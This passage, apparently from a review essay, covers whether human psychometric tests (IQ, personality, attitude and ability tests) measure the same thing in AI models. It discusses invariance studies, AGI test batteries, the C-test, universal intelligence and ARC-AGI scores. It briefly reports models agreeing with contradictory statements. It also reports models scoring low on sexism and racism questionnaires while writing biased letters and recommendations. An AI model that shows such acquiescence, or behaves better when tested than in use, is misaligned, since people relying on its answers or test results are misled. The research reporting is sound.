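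Comparing loadings is a more demanding check. Sühr and colleagues examined one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", from a test of the Big Five personality traits. In 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. They also gave the test to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times. There, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variance, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (0.24).

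But a hundred runs of one model are not much like 470 different people. If one person took the test a hundred times, most of the variation would come from mood and carelessness, and nobody would expect it to follow the Big Five. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so the analysis had to leave them out. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, but add that earlier experiments, which gave the model different personas to create variation, found no invariance either. The example is good evidence that repeated runs of GPT-4 don't vary as people do, but it can't show whether different models do, and it contains no data on intelligence.

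Invariance may also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that improves by ten percentage points in law gains 176 correct answers, while the same improvement in chemistry gains 30. A developer could raise a model's total score considerably by training it on law, but Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to call that a rise in general intelligence.

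### Personality and attitude questionnaires

Several studies have found that models' answers lack the expected structure. Peereboom and colleagues ran factor analyses on language models' answers to personality questionnaires. The resulting factors were arbitrary and, according to Lin, depended mainly on whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score. A likely reason is that models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Some have agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

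*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a similar 2023 study of three models, in which this tendency shifted answers by up to 1.5 points and the five-factor structure was missing. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency between items, was still sometimes high, and in those cases a tester who checked only reliability would have missed the problem.

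Newer models come closer when they imitate particular people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models information about real survey respondents and asked them to answer two Big Five questionnaires as those people would. On one questionnaire, Google's Gemma 4 grouped the items into the five expected traits however much information it had. But no model matched the human loadings. More than half the items differed significantly, often because the imitations' answers followed the traits more closely than real people's do. These results concern how well a model can play a person, not whether the model has a personality.

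The most favourable results come from Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave 248 people and four older models a 13-item questionnaire on whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to understand, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. To make the models' answers vary, they started each of 500 runs per model with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the remaining questions with its earlier answers in view. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 met the usual standards for loadings and reliability, but Llama 2 missed some.

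Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly each opinion predicts the intention to buy when the other stays the same:

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of usefulness | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Effect of ease of use | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Variance explained | 60% | 18% | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Li and colleagues counted these results as agreement with people because every effect is positive and statistically significant. But in people, ease of use matters about three times as much as usefulness, while in all four models usefulness matters more than ease of use. The high loadings are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that is given its earlier answers and stays consistent with them will answer similarly worded questions similarly, whether or not it has any attitude to shopping. The paper reports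 no formal test of invariance.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) asked whether test scores predict what models do. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with each other much as theory predicts. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism was 0.47, though with only 17 models its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8.

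Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white house-hunters, and advise on moral dilemmas. The models' test scores correlated weakly or negatively with their behaviour in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with phrases about warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to get lower racism scores but make more biased housing recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter doesn't. The models also often changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

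It is unclear how far these findings apply to intelligence tests. Attitude items have no correct answer, and developers train models to avoid offensive answers, so a model can get a good score without behaving well. But it can't solve a new matrix puzzle just by giving the answer its developers would prefer. Neither the poor results for questionnaires nor Li's better ones therefore show whether ability tests work for models.

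### Ability tests

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, is the closest thing to an invariance study of abilities. To test for differential item functioning, researchers check invariance one item at a time. They take members of two groups who did equally well on the rest of the test and see whether they also did equally well on that item.

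Zeinfeld and colleagues used a chemistry test with 22 questions, which 931 school students had taken, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. The newer ones were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For each item, Zeinfeld and colleagues fitted the equation

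log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where R is the score on all the other items and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item is easier or harder for chatbots by the same amount at every level of ability, much like a different intercept. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with ability, as it would with a different loading.

This method flagged 10 of the 40 entrance-exam items and 10 of the 22 chemistry items. In 7 of the flagged entrance-exam items, the gap changed with ability. Another method, which sorts test-takers into up to four ability bands and compares them within each band, flagged 29 entrance-exam items and 17 chemistry items.

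The chemistry results are a real case of similar totals with different contents:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| Average of all 22 | 71% | 76% |

Across the 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' percentages correlate at about −0.07, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.4. Knowing that students found a question easy did not help predict whether the chatbots would do well on it.

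These figures are strong evidence against invariance for these chatbots on the chemistry test, but the number of flagged items is uncertain. The significance tests treat the 120 chatbot results as independent, but the results came from only six models, so they carry much less information than results from 120 students would. Matching chatbots with students by their scores on the rest of the test works only if most of those other items are fair to both groups, which is doubtful when so many are not. The chatbots also read the tests from a PDF with figures and formulas, so some of their mistakes may reflect trouble with pictures instead of chemistry or mathematics. Even so, a score that depends on reading the page is not comparable with a student's.

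Other studies have found that people and models partly agree on which questions are hard. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared the probability a model assigned to the correct answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The correlation was 0.32 to 0.56 on one set of reading questions, but it was negative on some history questions for ten-year-olds. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between human ratings of mathematics problems' difficulty and models' accuracy on them. The correlation would be close to −1 if the same problems were hard for people and models.

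*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes similarly uneven results, and cites a study in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. If the loadings are similar, scalar invariance requires the order of difficulty to be much the same in both groups. These correlations are too low for that, at least on school subjects. None of the tests is an IQ battery, and the correlations could be higher or lower on matrix puzzles.

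### Prediction without invariance

Defenders of testing can reply that a score may be useful even if it means something different in a machine. A company choosing between two models for programming needs a test on which models that program better score higher. It doesn't need the test to measure the same thing in people. Sühr and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that benchmarks have driven progress because they rank models reliably, and the rankings often stay the same on new data even when the exact scores change.

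The reply works for comparisons among models, provided someone has checked the prediction on models. This check matters because, in Jung's results, a sexism test that seems to predict behaviour in people gave predictions in the wrong direction for models. The reply doesn't justify applying predictions from human data to models. The correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and school grades was found in people, and we can't assume it holds for a model with an IQ of 130. Sühr and colleagues note that rankings are stable only among models with the same training data. A model that does better than most people on one task may therefore do worse than them on a closely related one.

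### What a decisive study would need

To find out whether an IQ test measures the same ability in people and models, researchers would have to give both groups the same broad battery of unpublished items with the same instructions. They would then check whether the factor structure, the loadings, and the intercepts or thresholds match across the groups, in that order. The groups would need to overlap in ability, because researchers can't learn how the items work from a model that solves all of them.

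The hardest part of these tests is finding enough independent models. Detecting a drop in one factor loading from 0.6 in people to 0.4 in models would take well over 100 of them, by the usual formula for the error of a correlation. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but many of them derive from a few original models. Running each model many times doesn't help because, as Lin points out, repeated answers from one model are not independent observations.

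*LLMs as Math Examinees*, a conference abstract, proposes giving 300 models an international school mathematics test, TIMSS, and applying factor analysis and tests for differential item functioning to the results. A sample of 300 would be a great improvement on six chatbots, though many of the models may be closely related, and a test of one school subject can't replace an IQ battery.

Borsboom's definition of validity requires that the same attribute cause the scores in both groups, which even full invariance would not prove. Researchers can investigate the cause in machines in a way they cannot in people, by changing a model's training and testing it again. If extra training in reasoning raised scores on every subtest in proportion to its loading, including subtests unlike the training material, that would be good evidence of a common cause. If it raised scores only on puzzles similar to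 the training material, the matrix score would measure skill at matrices.

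## Human test batteries adapted for AI

Nobody has yet shown that an IQ test measures the same ability in people and in AI models. Some researchers have therefore dropped the single IQ score but still test models on a list of human abilities, one by one. Two groups have done this to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

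### Ten domains worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a leading developer of CHC theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors. The paper turns the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

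| Domain | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | College-level exams in science and history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Questions on long documents; finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Matrix puzzles; logic; planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reversing a list; questions about a film | 2% | 4% |
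| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing, drawing and mentally rotating things | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a mouse pointer | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

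Most points depend on passing a threshold. In on-the-spot reasoning, a system earns two points for deduction if it matches the human level of 86% on a set of logic questions. It earns one more if it makes fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning. Matrix puzzles are worth four points, two each for a version in words and a version in pictures. The testers use two private sets of puzzles and average the system's percentile ranks relative to people. For each version, they award one point if the average reaches the 50th percentile and two if it reaches the 90th.

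The 90th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 119, so a model with a matrix IQ of 120 gets the same credit as one with 145. The kind of test that led to headlines about an IQ of 136 contributes at most 4 of the 100 points.

To test long-term memory storage, the tester shows the system something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a phone number or some faces with names. The system then has 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester asks about the material in a new session, because a model could reread the story if the session were the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned no points in this domain.

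Thresholds make the scoring simple, but they can hide progress. A system earns the two points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of several tests, including a spatial reasoning test called SPACE. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-4o got 43.8% on part of SPACE and GPT-5 got 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and the human average but still earned no points for visual reasoning.

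The total is also harder to interpret than the definition of AGI suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues give no results for people who took the whole battery. Some thresholds come from human results, while others are round numbers such as 80% or 90%. A typical graduate would probably fall well short of 100%, since the battery includes competition algebra and multivariate calculus. One point is for generating a short video, which nobody can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents mastery of all the domains, not just a degree. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean it had 57% of an ordinary educated adult's abilities.

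### Scores for later models

OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The battery is a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can apply it to a newer model, but different graders might reach different totals.

Current models would probably score higher than GPT-5 on some of the tests. GPT-5 earned two of the four points for matrix puzzles, presumably for the version in words, since Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people when working from pictures. In July 2026 both the text and picture versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on Tracking AI's unpublished puzzles. If GPT-5.6 did equally well on the private sets, it would earn all four points.

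Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated in October 2025 a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the weaknesses but thought long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

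### How the combining rule changes the result

GPT-5's ten scores, each as a percentage of the ten points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero.

The choice between these averages depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The ordinary average assumes it can. A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would get 90%, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

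Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of p give the weakest domains more and more influence. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of all these results as the final score:

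| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Mean over all p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference. The geometric mean of 16% is more misleading, because it depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for each zero to keep the mean from being zero. Making that number ten times smaller would lower the mean by about a fifth. The final score of 24% is much less sensitive to the substitution, and would be about 22% with a true zero.

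Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on a benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and an easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary average instead.

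Fourati is right that a system with a complete gap in memory isn't general in the way a person is. But multiplying scores makes sense only if a zero means that the ability is absent, and here it means that the model passed none of the domain's tests. If GPT-5 passed a single one-point test of storage, such as reproducing a phone number or a limerick after two days, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 49%. One small improvement shouldn't turn a system with no general ability into one that is halfway to AGI. Fourati's measure would smooth this jump but not remove the problem. Without the tiny floor on scores, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would score only about 36%.

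### Percentiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, avoids this problem by giving no total score. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

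Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, some easy for people and some very hard. The tasks should be private, so that models can't have trained on them, and an outside organisation should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks as the models, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and their results are the human baseline.

Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, because many real tasks require knowledge people learn at school. This group differs from the age groups of a Wechsler test and from Hendrycks's well-educated adult, so the same performance could rank differently against each. If the sample's average were 103 on an ordinary IQ scale, for example, its median would be at the 58th percentile of the general population.

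The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

Most people would fail this standard. If the ten faculties follow normal distributions and every pair correlates at 0.5 in people, only one person in 11 is above the median on all of them. The other ten would have "significant weaknesses" by the same rule. If the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would pass. The standard is reasonable for a machine that has to take over any task from anyone, but it is much stricter than matching an average person.

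The paper reports no profiles of real systems, only three hypothetical examples. Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and were working with academic researchers on new private tests. Hendrycks's battery, by contrast, has produced results for two models.

### Sixty questions for people and models

AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions, which makes it harder to collect human baselines. Gignac argues for much shorter tests in *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025). Human intelligence tests typically have only 15 to 60 items, and people could take a benchmark of that length in one sitting. Test makers could also write several equivalent versions, which would help when one version leaks into training data.

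The study used the answers of 591 models to choose about 60 questions from each of three public benchmarks. HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, Winogrande tests the ability to work out what a word such as "it" refers to, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. The short tests had a reliability of 0.96 for Winogrande and 0.99 for the other two. Scores on the short and full versions correlated at about 0.90.

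These figures show that 60 questions can separate weak models from strong ones, but reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. If a new group of models varied only a tenth as widely as the original 591, a reliability of 0.99 would fall to about 0.50, even with the same amount of error in each score. The correlation of 0.90 is also lower than expected from two such reliable tests of the same thing. The selected questions may measure something slightly different from the full benchmark, or the relation between the two sets of scores may not be linear.

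The reliabilities also come entirely from models' results. Questions that separate 591 models could be so easy for educated adults that nearly all the adults would get full marks, and the test would barely distinguish between them. Researchers would have to give the short tests to people to find out. They could then compare both groups' results on the same 60 questions to check whether each question works the same way for people and models.

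### Whether the human list of abilities suits machines

Psychologists derived CHC theory from correlations between people's test scores. Speed and reasoning are separate broad abilities because people can be strong in one and weaker in the other. Machines may differ from one another in other ways than people do. When Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four CHC abilities to the results of 591 AI models, the statistical model failed.

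GPT-5's scores give another reason for doubt. It earned both points for working memory with text, but neither of the two for sounds and only one of the four for images. In the speed domain, it earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic. It also reasoned much better about matrix puzzles presented in words than in pictures. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which enlarging some visual puzzles made models do much worse, though the logic was the same. For GPT-5, the difference between text and other formats seems to have mattered at least as much as the difference between memory, speed and reasoning.

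Reddy goes further and argues that nobody can meaningfully evaluate language models with human frameworks, because any mind must use its own concepts to understand a very different mind. This may be a good argument against assuming that a model reasons as people do. But a tester doesn't need to understand how a system stores a phone number to check whether it can recall the number two days later.

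The best argument for using the human list is that anyone who wants to know whether AI can do everything an educated adult can needs a checklist of what educated adults can do, even if the items don't form natural groups in machines. Reynolds (2026) accepts this use in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. He argues that CHC theory can help researchers choose a broad range of tests, but that its usefulness for this doesn't show that machines have the same underlying abilities.

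The checklist therefore doesn't justify predictions such as "this model has a high reasoning score, so it will reason well at work". Each step from the test to the job needs its own evidence. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised that the design of their legal research tools prevented invented information. A later evaluation found invented information in the answers to more than 17% of queries. Burnell and colleagues agree that a cognitive profile can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

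A checklist of human abilities can also omit things that only machines do. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of sensing distance with lasers and producing images directly. They also had to add a category for reading text as digital symbols, since people can only see, hear or touch words. Both groups based their lists on research into human cognition, but the lists differ a good deal. DeepMind's treats attention and metacognition as separate faculties and leaves out speed, while Hendrycks's gives mathematics a tenth of the total.

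### Whether the weights should be equal

An IQ test can rely heavily on a few tasks because abilities correlate in people. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't want to assume that reasoning predicts other abilities as well in AI as it does in people, so they gave every domain the same weight. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) likewise treats the weights and the rule for combining scores as matters of judgement.

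Equal weights can seem odd. Avoiding invented facts is worth four points, as much as all the matrix puzzles, and quick reactions are worth as much as planning. Still, moderate changes to the weights don't affect GPT-5's total much. Doubling the weight of any one domain gives a total between 52% and 61%.

The way researchers divide abilities into domains can matter more. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, list 16 broad abilities from a recent version of CHC theory and note that storing memories and retrieving them once counted as a single factor. Merging these two domains again changes GPT-5's results considerably:

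| Domains | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's ten | 57% | 0% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 61% | 54% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 47% | 0% |

GPT-5's abilities are the same in all three rows. Its geometric mean is zero only because storage is a separate domain, and its ordinary average is higher because models learn a great deal from text in three of the domains. A profile avoids the problem of weights, but it still shows only the divisions its designers chose.

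### Speed, memory and tools

Because a model's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection, Burnell and colleagues don't treat speed as a faculty. They still want testers to report it for every task, since users care about it. In Hendrycks's battery, speed is worth ten points, and time spent thinking counts against the model. A hardware upgrade could therefore raise the score without any change to the model. Including speed is acceptable for comparing products on a given date, but it makes the score a misleading measure of what the model can do.

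A model can appear to remember last week's work if software puts the old messages back into its prompt or the model searches a file of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long prompts are expensive and fail when a task takes weeks, and that looking up facts isn't the same as learning from experience. They therefore ban external tools from their memory tests and suggest that continually updating the model itself might be a real solution.

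Burnell and colleagues test whether a system remembers, regardless of how it does so. If a product has a built-in notebook, they would test it with the notebook. Under Hendrycks's rules, a tester would first have to decide whether the notebook is an external tool. The same product could get zero for storage from one tester and nearly full marks from another. Testers can avoid this by running the storage tests with and without the notebook and publishing both results together.

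## Measures that need no human norm group

Hendrycks's battery and DeepMind's framework compare AI with people. Some computer scientists have instead tried to derive a task's difficulty from mathematics or from a description of the task, so that a score doesn't depend on how others did. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought machines needed such a measure because no sample of machines could serve as a norm group.

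### Difficulty as the length of a program

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test, which consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. In the series a, d, g, j, the next letter is m. A harder series is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between one series running backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and another moving forward two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

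The difficulty of a series, k, is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that produces it. For example, a simple programming language might have instructions to write a stored letter, move it one place forward or back in the alphabet, and repeat the program from the start. The first series needs five instructions: write, forward, forward, forward, repeat. The second needs two stored letters and six instructions: write the first letter, move it back, write the second letter, move it forward, move it forward again, repeat. The C-test's own language and counting method give k values of 9 and 12.

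The shortest program also determines the right answer. Logically, any letter could follow a, d, g, j, but a program that continued with b would need extra instructions for the exception.

In general, nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, because a shorter one might still be running and eventually produce the series. The C-test avoids this problem by counting running time as part of a program's length, so the search can stop.

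The test used series from k = 7 to k = 14. Its designers found easier series trivial and harder ones a real challenge. People who took both the C-test and IQ tests got similar results on the two. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the correlation strong but give no figure, and they describe the experiment as amateur. They also point out that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ.

The 960-line Perl program then scored slightly better than people on the C-test and solved some series with a high k. This damaged the case for the C-test, which was supposed to have what IQ tests lacked, a mathematical definition of the ability it measured. k counts the instructions needed to build a series from nothing, but a program that already contains the pattern "two alternating series" only has to check whether it fits. The mathematics still described the items correctly, but a high score didn't show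 that a program could find patterns its programmer hadn't anticipated.

### A score over every possible environment

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader definition, which they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the person or program being tested, and μ is an environment in which it acts and receives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate.

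Suppose there are only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always pays. In the second, the left button pays on one turn in four and the right button on the other three, in a fixed pattern. One agent always presses left. Another agent looks for patterns, which costs it a few mistakes at the start. If the shortest programs for the environments are 3 and 6 bits long, the first agent scores

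2⁻³ × 1 + 2⁻⁶ × 0.25 = 0.129

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Υ with lengths 3 and 6 | Υ with lengths 6 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.129 | 0.047 |
| Looks for patterns | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.127 | 0.127 |

With lengths of 3 and 6, the agent that can't learn scores slightly higher, because the simpler environment has eight times the weight of the other. The full sum includes many other environments with patterns, where the agent that learns would do better.

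The last column shows why the choice of reference machine matters. K(μ) depends on the programming language, and no language is obviously the correct choice. In a language with a built-in instruction for the pattern, the second environment could have the shorter description, which would reverse the ranking of the two agents. The lengths in two languages provably never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, the size of a program that translates one language into the other. But if that number is 20, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million.

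Universal intelligence also can't be computed, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, therefore call it a definition rather than a test. Its advantage over IQ is that it applies in principle to a person, a dog or a program without comparing them with one another.

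### One test for people and programs

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a version that people could use. Their test starts with very simple environments and makes them more complex and faster as long as the test-taker does well. The score depends on how far the test-taker gets. The examiner can stop at any time, though a longer test gives a more accurate score.

The task has to be the same for every test-taker, but the interface, meaning the way a test-taker receives information and responds, can vary. A person might see coloured shapes where a program receives numbers. The interface must not reveal part of the solution or hide part of the task. A bad interface can conceal an ability completely. Doctors thought Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until somebody realised she could spell out words by blinking. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the study of cognitive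 abilities in any kind of system "universal psychometrics".

In 2011 people and a program took a prototype of the test. The program used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. It can't read, talk or do anything else for which people need intelligence. Yet *Keeping tabs on Skynet* (2011), a Monash University press release, reports that it "scored competitively" with the human participants.

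Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave several possible reasons: the prototype didn't adapt to the test-taker, its patterns were simple, and it contained no random noise or social tasks. They concluded that the prototype might still be universal but did not measure intelligence properly. So even a test that any system can take, with a mathematical basis for its difficulty, needs evidence of validity, as an IQ test does.

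### How efficiently a system learns

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 1,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently. A program that reaches that standard after playing millions of games is skilled at chess but not intelligent in Chollet's sense. On his measure, a system scores higher if it can handle situations unlike those in its training, and if it needs less prior knowledge and experience to do so.

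Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea with tasks that should be new to every test-taker and need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of the game and plan.

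These tests have no norm group in the IQ sense, but they still rely on human results. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, has people play the games to set the difficulty and compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. It reports that people can solve every game, though this doesn't mean each person solved them all.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was extremely fast. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% at its launch. In July, the month in which GPT-5.6 got an IQ of 136 from matrix puzzles, ARC Prize's *Results* listed it at only 7.8%. The same list has three newer models close to or at the maximum. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives their scores in ARC Prize's standard set-up, which are much lower:

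| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best listed | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The difference lies in the software around the model. In the standard set-up, only the notes a model saves carry over between moves. The other set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's software, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. So GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July came partly from poor memory between moves. The higher score is the relevant one for a product that includes the better software, while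 the standard score allows a fairer comparison between companies.

The best systems now also learn these games in fewer moves than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. More reasoning before each move made the test cheaper because the model finished games in fewer moves. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of about $48,000, and 62.7% at maximum effort, at a cost of about $26,000.

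High ARC-AGI scores are still incomplete evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because the tests count the moves a model makes in a game but not the experience it gained in training. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that fixed sets of puzzles can become vulnerable to overfitting as developers create matching training data. Practice on similar games could likewise explain part of the rise in scores since March. It is unlikely to explain all of the rise, since ARC Prize scores models on unpublished games, but nobody outside the companies can say how much it explains.

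Specialised systems also do fairly well on the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that AlexNot, a program with no neural network, solved 13% of a public set of the puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. That is far below the leading models' scores, whereas the Perl program beat people on the C-test, so ARC-AGI-2 is much harder than the C-test to solve with a narrow method.

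The ARC-AGI tests are also of limited use as a lasting scale because the foundation replaces each version when AI catches up. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is to test the invention of new ideas, in early 2027. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding out what AI still can't do, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo objected to exactly this kind of selection in their reply to Detterman. A model's score can also fall from nearly 100% to almost nothing when a new version appears, though the model hasn't changed.

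### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which many large educational tests use, places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common version, the probability that someone answers an item correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. With a = 1, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and with a = 2 this rises to 88%. A further term can allow for guessing.

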